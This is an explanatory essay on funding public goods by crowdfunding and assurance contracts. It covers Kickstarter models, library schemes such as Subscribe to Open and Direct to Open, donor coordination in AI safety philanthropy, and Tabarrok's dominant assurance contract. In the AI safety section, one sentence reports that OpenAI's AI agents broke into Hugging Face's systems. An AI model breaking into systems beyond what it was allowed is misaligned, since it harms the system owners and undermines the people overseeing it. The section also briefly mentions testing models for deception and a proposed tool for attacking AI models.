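Kickstarter publishes the running total and pays the entrepreneur soon after the deadline. Strausz argued that the prospect of later sales can still deter the entrepreneur from taking the money without delivering, because people who didn't pledge can buy the product later. If 50 people pledge a total of $5,000 for the kit and the entrepreneur expects another 40 to buy it once it exists, taking the money brings in $2,500 and delivering brings in $3,200. In this account, people who want the product stop pledging when the campaign reaches its target and wait to buy it in shops, so the entrepreneur never learns how many are waiting.

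Strausz cites Ethan Mollick's finding that successful campaigns tend to beat their targets by small margins. The Tabby's Star campaign did, but Glowing Plant kept collecting money for about six weeks after reaching its target, and ARKYD finished 50 percent above its own. Glowing Plant and ARKYD are famous partly because they raised so much, so they don't refute the general pattern. But they show that backers don't always stop once a campaign reaches its target, especially when the team keeps adding rewards.

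The economists Hurkens and Ellman also challenged the proof. In a comment on *A Theory of Crowdfunding*, they argued that it depends on a condition Strausz had explicitly dropped, roughly that backers must never end up worse off than if they had stayed out. In a follow-up, *Fraud tolerance in optimal crowdfunding* (2019), they pointed out that this condition would rule out every campaign with any chance of fraud. Actual sites tolerate some risk of fraud, and Ellman and Hurkens showed that doing so raises profits and total benefit. Their criticism concerns which contract is best overall and doesn't affect the arithmetic in the table, where holding back part of the money makes running off with the rest less attractive.

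### Why research is harder to pay for on delivery

Nobody has to buy a published finding, so a researcher can't expect sales after the campaign. The nearest substitute is career advancement, since a good paper improves a team's chances of getting jobs and grants. Boyajian's team had this reason to finish the work regardless of what its backers did. A student about to leave science has much less of this incentive.

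Backers could provide the second payment themselves, but research usually needs its whole budget at the start. The ten donors who each value an $800 study at $100 would have to hand over the $800 before the work begins, so a deferred payment would be an extra cost. If a purely selfish researcher could run off with half the money, the deferred payment would have to be at least $400. The study would then cost at least $1,200, more than the $1,000 it is worth to the ten donors. Most researchers care about their work and need a smaller reward, or none, but donors who don't know the researcher can't tell which kind they are funding.

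Strausz's basic model also assumes that an entrepreneur who tries will succeed. The results carry over to projects with a known chance of failure, but researchers often run an experiment partly to learn how likely it is to work. Suppose the ten donors pay the reward only if the study finds an effect, and an honest study has an even chance of finding one. The reward then has to be $800 instead of $400 to give the same incentive, and an honest researcher gets none of it half the time. Paying only for positive results also gives the researcher a strong reason to exaggerate weak ones.

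Paying for completed work avoids this. Donors to the Tabby's Star campaign could have paid Las Cumbres every three months for the nights it had observed, and a charity that funds a clinical trial can pay for each patient who enrols. But someone has to hold the money and check the work. A site that charges 5 percent earns $200 on a $4,000 campaign, which won't pay for much checking.

### Fraud, bad estimates and null results

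Kickstarter asks backers to be patient with creators who make a good-faith effort, but outsiders have trouble judging good faith. Strausz therefore treats an entrepreneur who falsely but convincingly claims that a project failed as having run off with the money. Studies, including Mollick's, have found little fraud on reward-based sites, but they would probably miss many such cases.

None of the three campaigns looks like fraud. Evans posted 67 updates over four years, many about how hard the engineering was, and most backers who commented on the last one were supportive, although a few wanted refunds. Planetary Resources offered to return $1.5 million, which a fraudster would be unlikely to do.

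Both projects failed because of bad estimates. Holding back part of the payment does less to prevent those, since the teams were already trying. Smaller steps would have helped more. The Glowing Plant team could have first asked for enough to put all six genes into one plant, and asked for the rest only after that had worked. Kickstarter does something similar for manufactured products by requiring a working prototype. It cancelled a laser razor campaign that had raised more than $4 million because the makers didn't have one. A pilot study is the closest equivalent for research.

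A fundraiser that made a bad estimate can refund its backers only as much money as it has. Planetary Resources had just raised $21 million when it repaid its backers, while Evans's company had no money left.

A null result, where a team does the work properly but doesn't find what it was looking for, is a different case. If Tabby's Star hadn't dimmed until 2019, the backers would still have received the year of observations they paid for, and the team had warned them that they might need patience. Refunding them would have treated careful work as a broken promise. It would also have brought back the problem that led Boyajian's team to crowdfunding, because researchers who had to repay after every null result would propose only safe projects.

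## Libraries that pay jointly for open research

University libraries pay publishers large sums for access to research. Brigham Young University's library spends about $12 million a year on journals, databases and books, according to *Subscribe to Open Is Doomed. Here's Why* (2025), a post by the library's head, Rick Anderson, on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. Many librarians and publishers would rather such money paid for open access, which lets anyone read the work online for free. But once an article or book is free to read, a library can stop paying without its readers losing access.

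Four schemes have tried to keep libraries paying for open research that they could read for free. The money goes to publishing completed research, but the free-riding problem is the same as in funding the research itself.

### A price that falls as more libraries join

Knowledge Unlatched, an organisation that raises money from libraries to open scholarly books, ran a pilot with 28 new books from 13 publishers. The publishers would get a fixed "title fee" of $12,000 per book, or $336,000 in all. Knowledge Unlatched asked libraries to pledge at most $1,680 each by 31 January 2014. The books would become open access only if at least 200 libraries joined, the number needed to cover the fees at $1,680 each. If more joined, each would pay less. This resembles the rule in Marks and Croson's experiments that returned any surplus to the players in proportion to their gifts.

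The full report on the pilot, *Knowledge Unlatched* (2014), lists 297 participating libraries from 24 countries. According to Publishers Weekly's *Can Open Access Save the Scholarly Monograph?* (2014), each ended up paying $1,195, or $42.67 a book, when the average hardcover cost $95. A library that would otherwise have bought 13 or more of the books in hardcover therefore saved money by joining.

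A participating library would have saved more by staying out. The pilot drew 97 more libraries than the minimum, so it would still have gone ahead if any one of them had not joined. That library would have kept its $1,195, and each of the others would have paid about $4 more. Libraries couldn't be sure of this when they pledged, and many probably wanted to support open access anyway. The pilot shows that a few hundred libraries will join such a scheme once for a modest sum, but it can't show whether they would keep paying.

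### Particle physics divides the bill by country

The Sponsoring Consortium for Open Access Publishing in Particle Physics (SCOAP3) has paid publishers since 2014 to make articles in the field's leading journals free to read, at no cost to authors. Most of the money comes from libraries redirecting what they used to spend on subscriptions to these journals. In Canada, the library network CRKN calculates how much its members can redirect and collects their commitments, and 65 libraries have renewed theirs for 2025 to 2027.

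SCOAP3 bases each country's "fair share" of the budget on how many of the field's authors work there. An author with posts in several countries counts for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, if one of the posts is there. If one is at another particle physics laboratory, the author counts for the country that hosts it. Otherwise, the author counts for whichever of the countries has the highest GDP. In SCOAP3's example, Pavarotti of Italy writes a paper with Mozart, of Greece and Austria, and Gershwin, of the United States and CERN. Italy, Austria and CERN get a third of the paper each. The budget also includes an extra 10 percent for countries that can't reasonably be expected to pay, so SCOAP3 allows for some free riding.

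SCOAP3 signs multi-year contracts with publishers, and its partners commit for the same period, so it doesn't ask libraries each year whether enough of them will pay. If the partners committed too little, the consortium would presumably have to drop some journals, which could go back to charging for subscriptions.

SCOAP3 (2025) reports that it funded 75,004 articles between 2014 and 2024, more than 90 percent of the field. It spent €19.2 million on 16,222 articles in 2023 and 2024, or about €1,180 each. It projects that prices for partners will be 16 percent higher in 2027 than in 2013, half the increase that a 2 percent annual rise would have produced.

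The formula sets each country's share and divides the cost among a few large payers, though it doesn't force anyone to pay. b-on's *SCOAP3 Extended for an additional 3 years* counts more than 3,000 contributing institutions, but they come from only about 45 countries. If a country with a tenth of the authors withdrew, it would leave a gap of nearly €1 million a year, and everyone would know which country had caused it. Particle physics is also unusually easy to organise, because 11 journals publish most of its papers.

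### Subscribe to Open keeps the paywall in reserve

Annual Reviews, a non-profit publisher of journals that survey recent research, began a scheme called Subscribe to Open in 2020, which the publishing consultant Raym Crow helped to design. Every year, the publisher offers its current subscribers a renewal for the coming year. If enough of them accept, everyone can read that year's volume for free. Otherwise the volume stays behind the paywall, and the libraries that renewed can still read it.

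In the original version, all or nearly all current subscribers had to renew. According to C&RL News, a magazine for academic librarians, Annual Reviews used a 5 percent discount on the subscription price as a "carrot" and the paywall as a "stick". Crow and two colleagues at Annual Reviews said the scheme relies on economic self-interest and doesn't need libraries to be altruistic.

If too few libraries renew to meet the threshold, those that did get no refund, but they still get the journal. Their money isn't wasted, so the assurance problem disappears.

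The paywall also has a legal use, because some public universities aren't allowed to make donations. Crow argued, in a discussion below Michael (2020) in *Sustainable Open Access*, that renewing isn't a donation because a library can be certain of access only if it pays.

### Should one library renew?

Suppose a subscription costs $1,000, or $950 with the discount, and the library needs the journal. It can renew now, or it can wait and subscribe at full price if the volume turns out to be closed. The table shows what the library pays in each case.

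| What the other libraries do | This library renews | This library waits |
|---|---|---|
| Enough renew without it | $950 | $0 |
| They are exactly one renewal short | $950 | $1,000 |
| Too few renew, even with this library | $950 | $1,000 |

In the middle row the library is pivotal. It has to pay either way, and renewing saves it $50. The same is true in the bottom row. In the top row the volume opens anyway, so the library can free ride and save $950.

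The discount does very little to reduce that temptation. On average, waiting is cheaper for a library whenever the volume has more than a 5 percent chance of becoming open without its payment. David Crotty, a publishing specialist, told Crow in the same discussion that it is reasonable to risk losing 5 percent for a chance to save the whole price. He also doubted that a publisher would lose a returning customer over 5 percent.

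The paywall gives a library much more reason to renew if it can't subscribe later. Suppose it would have to go without a volume worth $3,000 to it. Renewing then leaves it $2,050 better off, so waiting is better only if the volume has more than about a 68 percent chance of opening anyway. For a journal worth $10,000 to the library, the chance has to be above 90 percent.

The scheme's critics and defenders therefore disagree mainly about how easily a library can resubscribe after cancelling. Anderson thinks a library that cancels runs almost no risk, since at worst it goes back to subscribing. Several people who replied to his article pointed out that by then the library may have spent the money on something else, or the university may have taken it back.

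Crow's other defence was that publishers don't announce the threshold, so a library can't work out whether its renewal matters. That makes free riding riskier, but as Crotty replied, some libraries will take the risk. A publisher could make every renewal matter by requiring all the libraries to renew, but a single cancellation would then close the journal to everyone else.

Publishers also offer extras that only subscribers get. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, gives subscribers access to a journal archive going back to 1665. If the archive is worth $300 a year to a library, the temptation in the top row falls from $950 to $650. An archive worth $950 would remove the temptation, but the library would then be willing to pay that much for the archive alone. The extra tends to lose value as more volumes become open and the closed ones get older.

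### A threshold that has to be met every year

Knowledge Unlatched had to sign up 200 libraries only once, and its 28 books are now permanently open, but a Subscribe to Open journal has to reach its threshold every year.

Repeated dealings can make people cooperate if cheating now brings a penalty later. Here the penalty is small. A library that skips one year saves $950. If its absence closes the next volume, the library pays $1,000 for that volume instead of $950, so it is still $900 ahead over the two years. The closure mostly hurts readers elsewhere who never had a subscription.

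Small losses of subscribers add up for the publisher. Suppose a journal has 200 subscribers and needs 190 to open. If 3 percent leave each year and nobody replaces them, it has 194 after one round and 188 after two, so it opens the first time but not the second. Lapsed subscribers are also hard to win back, which Crotty compared to selling a new subscription to a library that has no spare money.

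In Cadsby and Maynes's repeated games, contributions from players with a refund stayed close to the threshold. Renewing libraries are at least as well protected as those players, so their support seems more likely to drift slowly than to collapse.

Publishers may also hesitate to carry out the threat. In August 2025 Crotty complained that several had announced they weren't earning enough and then opened their journals anyway. A library that expects this can assume it is always in the top row of the table. He said he would trust the model more once he had seen a publisher close a journal again, and nobody in the discussion could name one that had.

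The medical publisher Karger put *Pediatric Neurosurgery*, which had been open access, behind a paywall for two years. Karger's *Subscribe to Open* reports that the journal reopened in 2026. That year Karger put a journal on developmental neuroscience behind a paywall after three years of open access, because too few libraries had subscribed.

### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

Most journals have met their thresholds. Project MUSE, a platform for humanities and social science journals, opened the 2025 volumes of more than 100 titles from 27 publishers, according to the Irish library consortium IReL. The Subscribe to Open Community of Practice (2025), which promotes the model, congratulated publishers in physiology, biochemistry, microbiology and mathematics on successful rounds.

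For 2026, De Gruyter Brill (2026) reported that every journal in its programme had met its renewal threshold, for the sixth year in a row. The Royal Society (2026) met its threshold at the first attempt. So did a group of 54 societies, museums and research organisations, according to Research Information's *BioOne reaches sustainability threshold for 2026 Subscribe to Open pilot*. The American Society for Microbiology met its threshold for the second time, according to Research Information's *ASM secures open access for six journals through S2O success*.

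| Publisher or platform | Journals in the scheme | Open in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| De Gruyter Brill | 124 | 124 |
| BioOne | 71 | 71 |
| EMS Press (mathematics) | 22 | 22 |
| Royal Society | 8 | 8 |
| American Society for Microbiology | 6 | 6 |
| EDP Sciences (mathematics) | 6 | 6 |
| Karger | 4 | 3 |

Only one of these 241 journals is closed. The true failure rate is probably higher, since publishers are keener to announce successes. Some of the successes were also narrow. EDP Sciences' *Road to Open* (2025) described support for its mathematics journals as "increasingly fragile" after a difficult round of renewals. The next round was harder, and only two of the six journals had met their targets by May 2026, according to EDP Sciences' *Open Access Status Update for Mathematics Journals in 2026* (2026). All six opened after organisations including the CNRS, France's national research agency,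 made up the difference.

EMS Press, the European Mathematical Society's publisher, set one funding target for opening its journals and a second, higher one for improvements such as formats that work better with assistive technology. *EMS Press announces third year of full open access* (Simonite, 2026) reports that libraries met the first target but not the second, and that EMS Press has delayed some of the improvements. Libraries risked a paywall only if they missed the first target. The result fits the idea that the threat of a paywall matters, although some libraries may not have had the money for more.

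These results don't show how many libraries cancelled, because new subscribers or a funder can offset the losses. One person who replied to Anderson said that renewal rates had been stable at Annual Reviews and at Berghahn, another early adopter. Anderson answered that a few good rounds don't prove much. Annual Reviews also points to a two- to threefold rise in readership, but Anderson had already argued in *Feasibility, Sustainability, and the Subscribe to Open Model* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2021) that use always goes up when something becomes free, and that this isn't evidence that libraries will keep paying.

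Some cancellations may be accidents. One reply described a librarian who didn't know that a group of journals had become open. Readers no longer had to log in, so her reports showed no use, and she put the journals on her list to cancel.

Anderson's main worry is about the university, which owns the library's money and allocates it for buying access. Once access is free, the library's request competes with everything else the university could fund, such as scholarships for five first-generation college students. Other library directors disagreed. Luke Vilelle of Hollins University said that his provost knew about the library's support for open access and appreciated it. Another director, who had worked under four provosts in three years, thought that none of them had time to look so closely, which protects the payments for now but doesn't mean the provosts support them.

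### Books with a guarantee for the buyers

MIT Press launched Direct to Open, a similar program for scholarly books, in 2021. Libraries pay a yearly fee that depends on their size and budget. If the fees for a collection reach its threshold by the deadline, all the new books in it become open access. If they don't, the books stay closed, but the libraries that paid get permanent access to them. Either way, those libraries also get temporary access to about 2,500 older books (Haddad-Null 2025, *CRL and NERL Renew Partnership with MIT Press*).

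At first MIT Press was flexible about the threshold. It opened all its spring 2022 books when more than 160 libraries had brought it halfway to a three-year target (Price, *Direct to Open Enables MIT Press to Publish Its Full List*, 2021). It reached its full funding goal in 2024, when it opened 79 books, and again in 2025, when it opened more than 80. By early 2025, 407 libraries had taken part (infoDOCKET, *MIT Press Publishes 2025 Direct to Open (D2O) Impact Report*, 2025), and the scheme has opened 320 books in total.

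For 2026, libraries could also support a separate collection from Duke University Press, which had its own threshold and missed it. Duke University Press' *Direct to Open (D2O)* lists 11 spring books that only paying libraries can now read. The press gave libraries until 30 April 2026 to fund open access to the nine autumn books. Duke had offered 20 new books a year and 250 older ones, a much smaller package than MIT's, so a library that paid mostly for the guaranteed benefits had less reason to join. Because Duke kept the spring books closed, its next deadline should be easier to believe.

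### Why libraries are easier to organise than the public

A publisher that converts an existing journal to open access knows who its customers are and what each paid last year. It can set a threshold close to its actual costs and ask every library for its usual amount. A library that paid $1,000 last year has shown that the journal was worth about that much to it, so the publisher has to guess less than the organiser of a plain assurance contract.

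Inertia also helps, because a library that does nothing different pays its usual invoice, whereas a household that did nothing in the Florida experiment gave nothing. JMIR Publications' *S2O and the Rise of Conditional Open Access* calls this "benign neglect" and objects to it. JMIR publishes only open-access journals, so it has no paywall to fall back on, and it complains that libraries keep old subscription journals going while neglecting publishers that opened long ago.

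Consortia reduce the number of decisions further, and some commit for three years at a time, so libraries have fewer chances to reconsider.

The possibility of exclusion probably matters most. Anderson compared Subscribe to Open with American public radio, where he says about 10 percent of listeners donate. A radio station can't cut off listeners who don't donate, but a publisher can put its next volume behind a paywall.

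Some organisations exclude individual free riders instead. According to a Canadian librarian who replied to Anderson, the National Film Board of Canada made its streaming films free to everyone but threatened to block universities that stopped paying for their old subscriptions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that publishes computer science research, planned to make all its journals free to read in January 2026, but researchers at universities without an agreement have to pay a fee to publish. Each university that cancels loses something whatever the others do, so neither organisation needs a threshold. The ACM's approach moves the barrier from readers to authors, which Subscribe to Open was meant to avoid.

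Subscribe to Open depends on having content to withhold and existing subscribers, and a new journal has neither. Crow said the model is better suited to mature journals with an established group of subscribers. He suggested that publishers could wait to launch a new journal until they had secured enough long-term support, which is a plain assurance contract without the threat of a paywall.

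## A few large donors: the giver's dilemma and AI safety research

Large donors to a field of research are often few enough to talk to one another directly. This mostly removes the assurance problem, since a donor who worries that others won't pay can ask them. But it can make free riding worse, because a donor who hears that somebody else will pay has a reason not to.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this the "giver's dilemma" in 2014. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, two donors, Alice and Bob, like the same charity, and either would fill its funding gap alone if necessary. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she can leave the charity to him and spend her money elsewhere. Bob can do the same, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. Effective Altruism Concepts' *philanthropic coordination* points out that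 if each leaves the charity to the other and gives to a second favourite, the charity they both prefer gets nothing. Karnofsky's ideal was for both to be honest and pay half each.

### Three ways to fill a $100,000 gap

Suppose a research group needs $100,000 more for next year. One large funder would pay all of it rather than see the group go without. Ten small donors have $5,000 each to give, and the group is their first choice. They think a dollar does 70 percent as much good at their second choice, which the large funder doesn't support, and 50 percent as much in the large funder's other grants.

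In a small donor's own judgment, giving $5,000 to the second choice therefore does as much good as giving $3,500 to the group. The table compares that gift with giving to the group under three policies the large funder might follow.

| Large funder's policy | A $5,000 gift adds to the group | Good done, in dollars to the group | Group's total if six of the ten give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills whatever gap remains | $0 | $2,500 | $100,000 |
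| Pays half the gap and no more | $5,000 | $5,000 | $80,000 |
| Matches each gift, up to $50,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $60,000 |

If the funder fills every gap, a $5,000 gift only reduces the funder's cheque by $5,000 and frees that money for its other grants. All ten donors do better to give to their second choice, and the funder pays the full $100,000. If the funder pays a fixed half instead, each gift adds its full amount to the project, so the donors have a reason to give. Matching makes giving more attractive, but by less than doubling each gift suggests, because the matching money comes out of the funder's other grants.

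The group might well prefer the funder to fill every gap, since it then gets its $100,000 whatever the small donors do. Total giving is $150,000 either way, as long as the small donors give the money they save to something else. The funder and the small donors are then competing over who chooses what the other $50,000 buys. If the small donors spend the money on themselves, that is ordinary free riding, and total giving falls to $100,000.

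Karnofsky (2016), in *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali*, discussed these policies with an economist under the names funging, splitting and matching.

### How GiveWell split the difference

GiveWell had to choose a policy for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The charities GiveWell recommended ran health and anti-poverty programmes rather than research, but the dilemma was the same. In 2014 GiveWell expected Good Ventures to give these charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. Good Ventures could have waited until the end of December and topped up each charity to its target. GiveWell rejected this because individual donors' choices would then have made no difference, and donors would have learned to wait. Instead, Good Ventures announced its grants before the giving season.

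One donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought the charity could use $6.3 million, and the donor thought $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, the charity would have raised about $6.3 million, and the donor would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, the charity would have raised about $7.3 million. They agreed on a total of $6.8 million, so the $1 million gift added $500,000.

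Later that month, GiveWell offered the same deal to anyone who disagreed with its targets and told it about their gift. It admitted that some donors might still wait or hide their gifts, but expected few to do so. One long-standing supporter noted that donations offset each other over time, because a charity that raises too much one year will probably get a smaller recommendation the next. Announcing a grant early therefore protects small donors' gifts from being offset that season, but less reliably after that.

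*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's blog, objects to the whole approach. It argues that Good Ventures had no need to treat other donors as opponents before they had started holding back, and that a fair share should reflect how much larger Good Ventures was. If the large funder in the example gives away $10 million a year and the ten small donors give $50,000 between them, a proportional split would leave the small donors paying about $500 of the $100,000, which is almost the same as the large funder filling every gap.

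### Why donors may not believe a threat to walk away

Matching works only if donors expect the funder to leave unmatched money unspent. Suppose the group needs the full $100,000 to do anything useful. Six donors give a total of $30,000, the funder matches it, and the deadline passes with $40,000 missing. If the group's work is worth $150,000 to the funder, paying the last $40,000 leaves the funder $110,000 better off than letting the group fail. Donors who foresee this will expect the funder to fill the gap, and will give to their second choice instead. Game theorists call the funder's threat to withhold the money non-credible, because carrying it out would hurt the funder.

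A funder that deals with the same donors every year has more reason to carry out its threat to walk away. Suppose the donors would never give again after a rescue, but all ten would give every year from then on if the funder walked away. A rescue would then cost the funder an extra $50,000 every later year, so walking away would pay off after three years. But the funder would have to be confident about how the donors would react, and meanwhile a good research group would have closed.

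The threat is easier to believe when the funder has a long list of projects it likes almost as much, because it loses little by walking away. Publishers in Subscribe to Open are also in a stronger position than a funder, because they still collect subscriptions when they put a journal behind a paywall.

### AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing whether a model deceives its users. Its supporters describe it as a public good because any AI company can use a published test, and if companies use it, people who never paid for it are safer too. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

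Some of the work also brings private benefits. AI companies do their own safety research, and testers can charge companies for evaluating models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, according to an estimate by Manifund, a website that raises money for charitable projects. Free riding is a bigger problem for research that no company wants to buy.

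A few funders pay for much of AI safety research. Tuna and Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion across all its causes since 2014. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the organisations OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, roughly nine times what Manifund has paid out to all its projects.

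Much more money may be coming. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the AI company Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, though only part of that is likely to go to AI safety. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

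More money could make the giver's dilemma worse. Manifund expects a lot of new funding for AI safety but sees too few good projects to spend it on. If Manifund is right, several rich donors will want to support the same groups, and each will be better off if another pays.

The donors could also all lose money at the same time, because Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, suspects that the field's main funders all depend heavily on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely AI companies' valuations or revenue were to fall by 80 percent within two years. One person he consulted guessed somewhat more than 10 percent. After such a fall, a group that lost one funder could have trouble finding another, even if the funders had previously split its costs fairly.

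### Manifund's minimum funding level

Manifund calls itself a "Kickstarter for nonprofits" and has provided $18 million to 520 projects, many of them outside AI safety. Each project has a minimum and a higher funding goal. Pledges go through only if they reach the minimum and Manifund's staff approve the project. Otherwise, donors get their money back. This is an assurance contract, without the refund bonus that some people have proposed for AI safety research.

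AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers into the field to work on research projects, asked for at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000 in a campaign closing on 6 March 2026. The campaign had raised nothing with 41 days left, according to Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had promised to match each dollar.

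The minimum was far below the camp's basic budget of $126,000, as $20,000 in pledges would have brought only $40,000 with the match. Unless the camp had other income, its donors could have met the minimum and still seen the camp fall short. A low minimum protects the fundraiser from ending up with nothing, but it weakens the assurance that donors are supposed to get.

Other AI safety proposals on Manifund have also shown no pledges, including one for $10,000 to build a tool that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses and one for $2,500 to translate and publish a report. Pledges can arrive late, so a page showing $0 doesn't prove that a campaign has failed. But donors risk nothing by pledging early, so fear of wasting money can't explain the lack of pledges.

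Manifund has clearer results from a 2024 experiment with projects from many fields. Investors offered to buy shares in any prize money a project might later win, and the offers went through only if they covered the project's minimum costs. Manifund calls these sales "assurance contract auctions". According to Manifund, 12 projects reached their minimums and raised about $50,000 in total, or roughly $4,200 each. In the same round, the blog Astral Codex Ten gave 33 other projects $1.35 million directly, about $41,000 each. Manifund struggled to attract investors, although the shares offered them a private return.

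### Joint rounds and shared bills

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used what it calls the S-Process for its 2025 round. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, which usually falls as the organisation receives more. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much money to entrust to each evaluator, and software turned all these estimates into recommended grants that he could adjust. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants worth $34.33 million.

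Because Tallinn was the only funder, this process coordinated the evaluators but didn't share the cost with other donors. SFF tried to share the cost through matching pledges, which it hoped would bring in more donors and make organisations less dependent on it. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the total, or 28 percent, and organisations that accepted part of their money this way scored higher in the evaluation. AI Safety Camp had $90,000 of its original $110,000 in matching money left, which suggests that outside donors had already given about $20,000. Some of them might have given anyway, so this doesn't show how much extra money the match raised.

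The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists what the evaluators would have recommended with $5 million or $15 million more. METR, which measures what AI models can do, would have received another $220,000 in the first case and $1.21 million in the second. Donors can use the list to find grants that Tallinn isn't already set to make. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million and kept the matching programme.

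Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, built a platform where several funders can share the cost of a project. Lightcone Commons explains that this is needed because in business everyone wants to invest first, but in charity "everyone wants to be last". When two funders want the same project, they pay in proportion to what each gives in that round. If one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, they would pay $75,000 and $25,000 of a $100,000 funding gap.

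The rule removes the argument over shares but relies on funders being honest about what they want. The smaller funder could save $25,000 by showing no interest in a project the larger one was sure to support. Funders can also see a simulation of where everyone's money would go before they commit, which helps honest funders plan but also makes it easier for dishonest ones to hide their interest in a project. Lightcone's earlier tools helped distribute more than $100 million, mostly through SFF, but that total doesn't show whether sharing costs led anyone to give more.

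Funders can also run a call for proposals together. In autumn 2026 Astralis Foundation, in collaboration with Macroscopic Ventures, offered around $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. When funders decide on applications together, each has less room to wait for the other to fund a project.

### When funders disagree

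In SFF's 2025 round, a group of three evaluators called the Freedom Track recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, and the other evaluators recommended nothing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation, got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the six evaluators in the Main Track. The evaluators may have disagreed about the organisations' merits, or the Main Track may have been happy to let the Freedom Track fund them. The published totals fit both explanations.

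A missed threshold is just as ambiguous, because a project can fail without any free riding. Suppose a project needs $100,000, and four of ten donors value it at $20,000 each while the other six think it worthless. It would fail even if everyone paid what they thought it was worth, because that comes to only $80,000. A refund would spare the four any loss. Matching might get the project funded, but the large funder would be spending money on something most donors didn't want. If the four are right about the research, they need to persuade the others, which a contract can't do.

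Manifund addresses this dilemma by letting people with different views fund projects separately. It gives budgets to "regrantors", who choose projects themselves, and in 2025 thirteen of them gave away $2 million. In 2023 four regrantors together gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new AI safety group that had no other funding yet. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that this success alone justified the cost of the whole programme, though it chose the example in hindsight while raising money for the next round.

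Three regrantors also gave Apollo Research $335,000 that year. Manifund rates those grants lower because Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given Apollo $2 million. A donor loses little by waiting to give last when others are sure to give, but a new group that only one or two people believe in may never start if those people wait.

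## The dominant assurance contract: a bonus if the campaign fails

A refund protects donors from losing money if a campaign fails, but those who expect it to fail still have nothing to gain by pledging. Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser who misses the threshold returns the pledges and also pays every pledger a refund bonus.

Under a dominant assurance contract, if at least *K* people sign, each signer pays *S* and the organiser carries out the project. If fewer than *K* sign, signers pay nothing and the organiser gives each of them *F*. People who don't sign never pay or receive money, but they benefit from the project if it goes ahead.

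### Why signing is the best choice

Ten donors each value an $800 study at $100. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Tabarrok offered them a contract with a price of $80, a $5 bonus if the campaign fails, and a threshold of all ten donors.

| What the other nine do | This donor signs | This donor doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sign | Gains $20 | $0 |
| Eight or fewer sign | Gains $5 | $0 |

If all nine others sign, the tenth donor's signature decides whether the study happens, and signing gets that donor a study worth $100 to them for $80. If anyone else stays out, the campaign fails whatever this donor does, and signing earns $5. Signing is better in both rows, so it is a dominant strategy. The donor doesn't have to predict what the others will do or know that they are rational.

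All ten sign, the study goes ahead, and the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares this with deposit insurance. If savers know they will get their money back even if their bank collapses, they have no reason to rush to withdraw it, so the bank doesn't collapse and the insurer pays nothing.

The organiser doesn't expect to pay the bonus, and it can be very small, as long as it is worth more to a donor than the trouble of signing. If filling in the form is $1 worth of trouble, a donor who expects the campaign to fail still gains $4 by signing for a $5 bonus. Nobody signing is therefore no longer an equilibrium, as it is under the plain contract.

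The organiser could charge $99.99 instead of $80 and signing would still be dominant, which would leave a profit of almost $200. Tabarrok expected competition between organisers to push the price down to $80, because offering a contract costs very little. The donors would then have to coordinate enough to choose the same organiser.

The organiser must be able to pay the bonuses, though. If nine donors sign and the tenth forgets, the organiser owes $45. If each donor has a 5 percent chance of forgetting, all ten sign only about 60 percent of the time, and the organiser pays an average of about $18 in bonuses. Raising the price from $80 to about $83 would cover that average.

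A donor who values the study at less than the price is a bigger problem. Suppose the tenth donor values it at $70. They lose $10 by signing if the other nine also sign, so they will sign only if they think the chance of that is less than one in three. The bonus won't persuade them if they expect the others to sign. If they stay out, the study doesn't happen and the organiser owes $45 in bonuses.

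The bonus can also be too large. With a bonus of $30, nine signers would collect $270 from a failed campaign, more than the $200 that all ten donors together gain from a successful one. The nine could pay the tenth donor $50 to refuse, and everybody except the organiser would be better off. With a bonus of $5, the nine would collect only $45, too little to make this worthwhile.

### A threshold below the whole group

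Now suppose the organiser needs only nine of the ten donors to sign, and charges $90 so that nine payments cover the study. The bonus is still $5.

| What the other nine do | This donor signs | This donor doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sign | Gains $10 | Gains $100 |
| Exactly eight sign | Gains $10 | $0 |
| Seven or fewer sign | Gains $5 | $0 |

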